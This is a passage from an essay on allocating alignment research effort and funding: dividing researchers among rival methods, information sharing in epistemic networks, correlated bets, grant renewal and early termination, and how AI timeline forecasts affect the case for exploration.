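Supervisors can reduce the risk by setting a time limit for each approach while keeping the trainee on the same problem. A trainee who wants to detect deception in language models could test a different detector in each of three sprints, using the same test cases. Each sprint would have a clear result, and the trainee would know more about the problem after every failure. For a theoretical question, two weeks might be enough to find a counterexample or prove a special case. Some problems can't be divided this way, and trainees who take one on need a supervisor who will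 vouch for them before they have results.

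## How a field and its funders can spread their bets

Under the stopping rule for single projects, a researcher should move to whichever idea has the best prospects. If everyone in a field applies the rule to the same evidence, they will all end up on the same idea, and nobody will find out whether the others would have worked. A field may therefore need some people who persist with ideas that look worse.

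Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues for dividing researchers among rival theories, using an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, according to which burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's account, in which burning materials combine with oxygen. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51% to 49% until noon on a day in 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result. With the evidence so evenly balanced, anyone directing the research would have wanted some chemists on each theory both before and after noon.

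Kitcher also defends people who keep working on a theory for longer than others do. Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but his work gave the theory every chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and geologists later accepted that continents move.

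Distinguishing pursuit from acceptance only partly solves the problem. All the chemists could have believed the stronger theory while some worked on the weaker one. But as Kitcher points out, someone who only wants true beliefs has little reason to work on a theory that is probably false, unless they consider how many colleagues are already working on the alternative.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

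Kitcher works this out for a community that has two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If at most one of the methods can work, the best number of people to put on method 1, out of N in total, is

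n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the two methods have long-run chances of success of 50% and 30%. The formula gives 11.3, so 11 people should use method 1 and nine should use method 2. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then 70%, compared with 49% if all 20 used method 1. The twentieth person on method 1 would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on method 2 would add 5.4. With only two chemists, however, both should use method 1. Dividing people makes sense when there are many of them, a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join, and the methods have similar prospects.

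Ambition can produce a similar division without anyone planning it. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 chemists are using the same method, each has a good reason to switch to the other. In this example, they stop switching when 14 are using method 1 and six are using method 2, which gives a 68% chance of success. Although these chemists care only about the prize, as a group they do much better than 20 who all choose the method most likely to work.

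If a method needs a critical mass of people before it has much chance of success, nobody gains by switching to it by themselves, so everyone may stay on the popular method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because a director who switches methods brings a whole group along.

*Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, reports that slightly weakening two of the model's assumptions changes its results qualitatively, so the model can't show that competition for credit produces the best division of labor. Alignment also has no equivalent of the model's prize. Researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, and they can earn citations and jobs by joining a popular direction even if it solves nothing. Competition for credit may therefore draw people into crowded directions instead of pushing them out.

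### Sharing results and settling too early

Kitcher assumed that scientists know each method's prospects. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who have to learn these prospects by trying the methods. One of his examples was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly, but his study convinced most researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later found one, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

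*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, update their confidence by Bayes' rule, and choose again. A simulation ends when everyone is almost certain that the new drug is better, or when everyone uses the old one. In the second case, the doctors can't discover their mistake because nobody is testing the new drug.

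Zollman found that groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse option. Suppose a doctor is 55% confident that a new drug is better than the old one, and a colleague reports that it worked for only 470 of 1,000 patients. A result at least that poor happens by chance about 3% of the time, but it lowers the doctor's confidence to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. If ten doctors share everything, that one report could persuade everyone who was less than 56% confident to stop testing the new drug. If they sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbors, most of them never see the report.

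Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that sharing less helps only on hard problems. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when each doctor collected more data. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

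Alignment has some features of a hard problem in this sense, since the field is fairly small and experiments often can't distinguish a sound method from one that only appears to work. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also think that instead of withholding data, it is better to have some people keep testing an option that looks worse, or to require more evidence before the group abandons one. Both remedies let everyone see all the results. This seems right for alignment, where unpublished failures already make it harder to judge popular methods.

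Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems, but adds that exploration is a public good: one person gives up time on the option that looks best, and everyone learns from the result. People who decide for themselves will therefore tend to explore too little. In several laboratory experiments, groups searching for good solutions did better when members saw less of one another's work, which encouraged them to try different things. But anything that preserves variety also delays agreement on a good answer. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, by Wu and O'Connor, takes this delay into account in comparing ways to preserve variety temporarily.

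The kind of information people share matters as well as the amount. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, returned to phlogiston and simulated two groups with different evidence. One group measured how much gas burning materials take up. The other measured whether the materials gain mass, and this evidence favoured oxygen. Everyone began by giving the phlogiston and oxygen theories equal chances. When the groups told each other only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the gas group ended up favouring phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups ended up favouring oxygen.

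In this simulation, the group with the better evidence was right, so spreading its conclusion helped. In Zollman's model, a misleading result can spread just as easily. An alignment team that publishes a negative result could reduce this risk by stating, separately from the result, how confident it is in the whole research direction and what that confidence depends on. Other teams could then see whether ten people doubt an idea for different reasons or because of the same experiment.

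AI tools could make researchers agree too soon even if they never talk to one another. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated researchers who searched for the best combination of methods with help from an AI system. Giving everyone the same advice helped only if the problem divided neatly into parts and the researchers relied on the system moderately. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar approaches and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that divided neatly, but advice suited to each researcher's situation helped with a wider range of problems.

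AI agents can also converge on the same papers when they influence one another. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) compares communities of 100 agents selecting from 114 papers. Communities whose agents chose independently covered 68 to 79 of the papers, while those with social information covered 52 to 55. The communities with social information also made about 17% fewer selections, which may account for some of the difference, but their coverage was 29% lower.

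### Bets that fail together

A varied list of projects may still depend on a single assumption. Suppose a funder supports 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Now suppose all 20 depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, and the funder can still expect one success on average. But the chance of at least one falls to

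0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 44%

If the funder wants to add up many small improvements, this difference may not matter, because the average is the same. It matters a great deal if one good solution would be enough and having none would be a disaster.

Adding more projects that depend on the same assumption can't raise the chance of at least one success above 50%. Dividing the 20 projects equally between two independent assumptions raises it to 55%, and dividing them among four raises it to 60%. The best project to add may be one with a lower chance of success by itself. A twenty-first project that depends on the original assumption has a 5% chance of success but adds only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. An unrelated project with a 2% chance adds 1.1 points.

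A shared assumption can be an advantage if somebody can test it early. Suppose the funder uses one project's resources to test the assumption. If it is true, the other 19 projects go ahead, each with a 10% chance of success. If it is false, the funder replaces them with 19 independent projects that each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one success is then 74%, higher than for the 20 independent projects. For example, repeating the old tests on individual neurons would have taken little work compared with all the research on sparse autoencoders that depended on the result.

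### Evidence on funding

The best-known study of how funding affects risk-taking compares two ways of supporting biologists in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for three to five years and is unforgiving of failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, funds people for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and encourages them to change approach when something isn't working.

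Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%, compared with NIH-funded scientists who had won similar early prizes. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work before the appointment. Their research topics changed more as well. These results fit the idea that they took bigger risks.

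The study was observational, and HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptionally well. According to MIT News, the study followed 73 HHMI scientists and compared them with groups of 393 and 92. Azoulay and colleagues matched the scientists on their records before the appointment, but HHMI may have noticed promise that those records don't show. HHMI scientists also had more prestige and may have had more money and better students. The blog Nintil says the effect may be too large to be true and doubts that a programme for a small elite would work as well on a larger scale. It is plausible that longer grants lead to more hits, but the study is not enough reason to expect them to double the number in alignment.

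More recent evidence suggests that ordinary grant review discourages risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods from 1980 to 2015, measured risk in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest.

| Measure of risk | Fall in the renewal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The work disrupted earlier research | 11.1 |
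| Its papers were extreme successes or failures | 9.5 |
| It moved away from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 |
| It differed from what others in the field studied | 4.0 |

Some of this penalty may be justified, since funders have good reason not to renew failed projects. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that were cited more often in patents, which suggests that reviewers were too cautious. The penalty was also larger in new areas of research and for inexperienced scientists, both of which are common in alignment.

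There is much less randomized evidence. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe one experiment that randomly assigned proposals to reviewers and another that varied the reviewers' scores to see how scientists value disagreement. Neither experiment measured how risky the proposals were or tested whether a different kind of grant leads to better research.

Funders and scientists tend to blame each other for the lack of risky research. In *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026), the biologist Carl Bergstrom recalls a European funder boasting that 80% of the projects in its high-risk programme had produced major advances. If that is true, the projects were probably not very risky. Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross argue that funders favour likely successes because they must judge research in advance, while scientists choose safe projects because their colleagues judge them by what they produce. Bergstrom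 would like funders to fund people rather than projects more often, and to evaluate the work afterwards.

### Ending projects without punishing people

Funders can tolerate failure and still end projects early, as the US energy agency ARPA-E does. Its programme directors can end a project, cut its budget or time, or extend it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data and found that directors changed projects often, especially their timelines. Poor results influenced these decisions more than strong ones did. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results such as publications than projects that ended up the same size without cuts. This suggests that directors were mostly cutting the weaker projects, though disruption from the cuts could also explain some of the gap.

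The directors also take risks when they choose projects. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors tend to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagree, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. A funder that ranks proposals by average score would reject many of these. It can reasonably accept them if it can stop the ones that go badly.

Suppose every project takes three years and has a 10% chance of success, and the funder can pay for 30 years of work. Funding ten projects to the end gives one expected success. Now suppose a review after the first year stops 60% of the projects that would fail and none of those that would succeed. The savings let the funder start about 16 projects instead of ten, and expected successes rise to 1.56. If the review also stops a fifth of the projects that would succeed, the figure is still 1.28. But if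 it stops half of them, the figure falls to 0.82, which is worse than having no review.

The calculation assumes that researchers propose the same projects whether or not there is a review. If losing a grant could end their careers, they may propose safer projects. Azoulay and colleagues draw on a model by Manso in which a funder encourages exploration by promising not to dismiss people after poor early results, even when dismissal would look efficient at the time. HHMI's rules come close to this: the first review is fairly lenient, the second depends more on performance, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. An alignment funder could similarly end a project after six months and let the researcher use the remaining money for something else.

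It is uncertain how well ARPA-E's approach would work in alignment. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes directors' independence and active management as important, but says they don't ensure success. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the approach suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, which describes much of alignment. But while a director can measure whether a battery stores more energy, one who ends alignment projects because of poor early scores may remove those that address failures no current test can detect.

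### How alignment funders choose

Large alignment funders often publish a list of subjects and invite proposals. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and asked applicants to start with a short expression of interest. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. A long list spreads money over many subjects, but only those the funder has already thought of.

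In an undated funding call in *AI alignment topics*, Christiano expected to support either unusual topics or researchers with unusual backgrounds, though he did not exclude traditional projects. He suggested, among other topics, finding more precise arguments about which alignment approaches won't work and why. Funding such arguments is a good way to support negative results, because a researcher can succeed by ruling out an approach.

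AE Studio, a software consultancy that uses its profits to fund research, decided to look for neglected approaches to alignment. It argued that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible directions, and that progress on the popular ones may lead to a dead end. It therefore wanted "many shots on goal" and listed ten ideas. One was to find out how the brain produces empathy and altruism and build similar mechanisms into AI. Another was to train models with brain signals instead of people's ratings. The company also planned small prizes for other people's suggestions and admitted that many of its own ideas might be ill-conceived.

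Kitcher's model supports part of this reasoning, since the first person on a neglected method can add much more than the twentieth on a popular one, but only if the neglected method has reasonable prospects. People may have neglected an idea because it violates a constraint they already understand. The ten ideas are also less independent than they look, because three of them require better brain-computer interfaces and would all fail if that technology arrived too late. A funder could check for this by writing down the main assumption behind each project and counting how many projects would fail if it were wrong.

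Calls for proposals explain how funders choose projects, but usually not when they end projects. Alignment funders could help by publishing how many projects they ended early, why, and what the researchers did next. Other funders could then learn whether early decisions to stop tend to be right.

### Does the field select easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that the field selects for easy problems. He compares alignment researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. People who attempt the hardest problems tend to get stuck, then leave or switch to something easier. Meanwhile, those who choose easier problems get results, which attract funding and newcomers. The field can therefore drift toward easy problems even though nobody decided that they matter most.

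A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers work on hard problems and have a 10% chance of a visible result each year, and 50 work on easier ones and have a 60% chance. Each year, funders renew everyone with a result and half of those without one. After three years, about eight of the first group and 26 of the second remain, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 25%. The NIH figures make it plausible that something like this happens when grants come up for renewal.

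One reply is that researchers find out whether they are making progress by getting visible results. Someone who has worked on a hard problem for five years without visible results may be close to a solution or on a hopeless path, and often nobody can tell which. Work on easier problems also produces tools and test cases that people can later use on harder ones.

Some researchers disagree about which problems matter. Christiano's estimates imply that existing methods could probably work until AI is broadly superhuman. If so, improving those methods is among the most useful things researchers can do, even though it is easier than finding new foundations. Wentworth sees little value in this work.

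The selection effect is a concern even for people who reject Wentworth's view of which problems matter, because a field should decide how many people work on hard problems instead of losing those researchers by accident. Funders could reserve some grants of three years or more for problems where they don't expect early results. They could judge renewals by whether the researcher has ruled out approaches, found a more precise version of the problem or explained why earlier attempts failed. These criteria would make it harder for researchers to use a problem's difficulty as an excuse for having learned nothing.

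### Exploring under a deadline

A three-year grant is useful only if there are three years left. Kitcher's paper includes a rule for how urgency affects the choice between two theories. Dividing people between them is better than putting everyone on the more probable one if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems, u₁ is the value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the value of settling the question after dividing people. Suppose the probabilities are 60% and 40%, p is 0.5, u₁ is 100 and u₂ is 60. The left side is 30 and the right side is 20, so the community should divide. If a deadline reduces the value of the later answer to 30, the left side falls to 15, and everyone should work on the more probable theory.

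The same thing happens when a group chooses between finishing known methods and exploring a new one. Suppose finishing a known method takes one year and exploring a new direction takes four. Each has a 20% chance of producing a result, worth 1 for the known method and 10 for the new direction. Results are worth nothing if they come too late.

| Chance that there is still time after 1, 2, 3 and 4 years | Expected value of four finishing projects | Expected value of exploring |
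|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 80%, 45%, 25%, 15% | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Exploring is twice as good if there is more time and slightly worse if there is less, so its value depends entirely on the chance that four years remain. Two people who agree that powerful AI will probably arrive soon can still disagree about exploring if one thinks a long delay is fairly likely and the other doesn't.

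Forecasts from late 2026 put the deadline very close. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was reported in October to expect artificial general intelligence within two to three years. These forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different milestones, and alignment research won't necessarily become useless at either one. The AI Futures Project expects later dates if developers deliberately slow down.

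Forecasts can also change quickly, and a whole portfolio can depend on the date it assumes. Before the November update, even the team member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would exist before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A funder that had planned only for the 2030s would have been left with many unfinished projects, but switching entirely to 2027 would leave it with little to show if the forecasts moved back.

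It therefore seems best to move most people toward work that can help within a year or so, while keeping some on longer projects. The longer projects are easier to justify if they produce something useful along the way, such as a counterexample or a test others can use. Automated researchers may also shorten some of them, since agents can now test many ideas at low cost when a good automatic score exists. A researcher who can't finish a new direction in time could still describe the idea and a test for it precisely enough for other people or AI agents to continue it.
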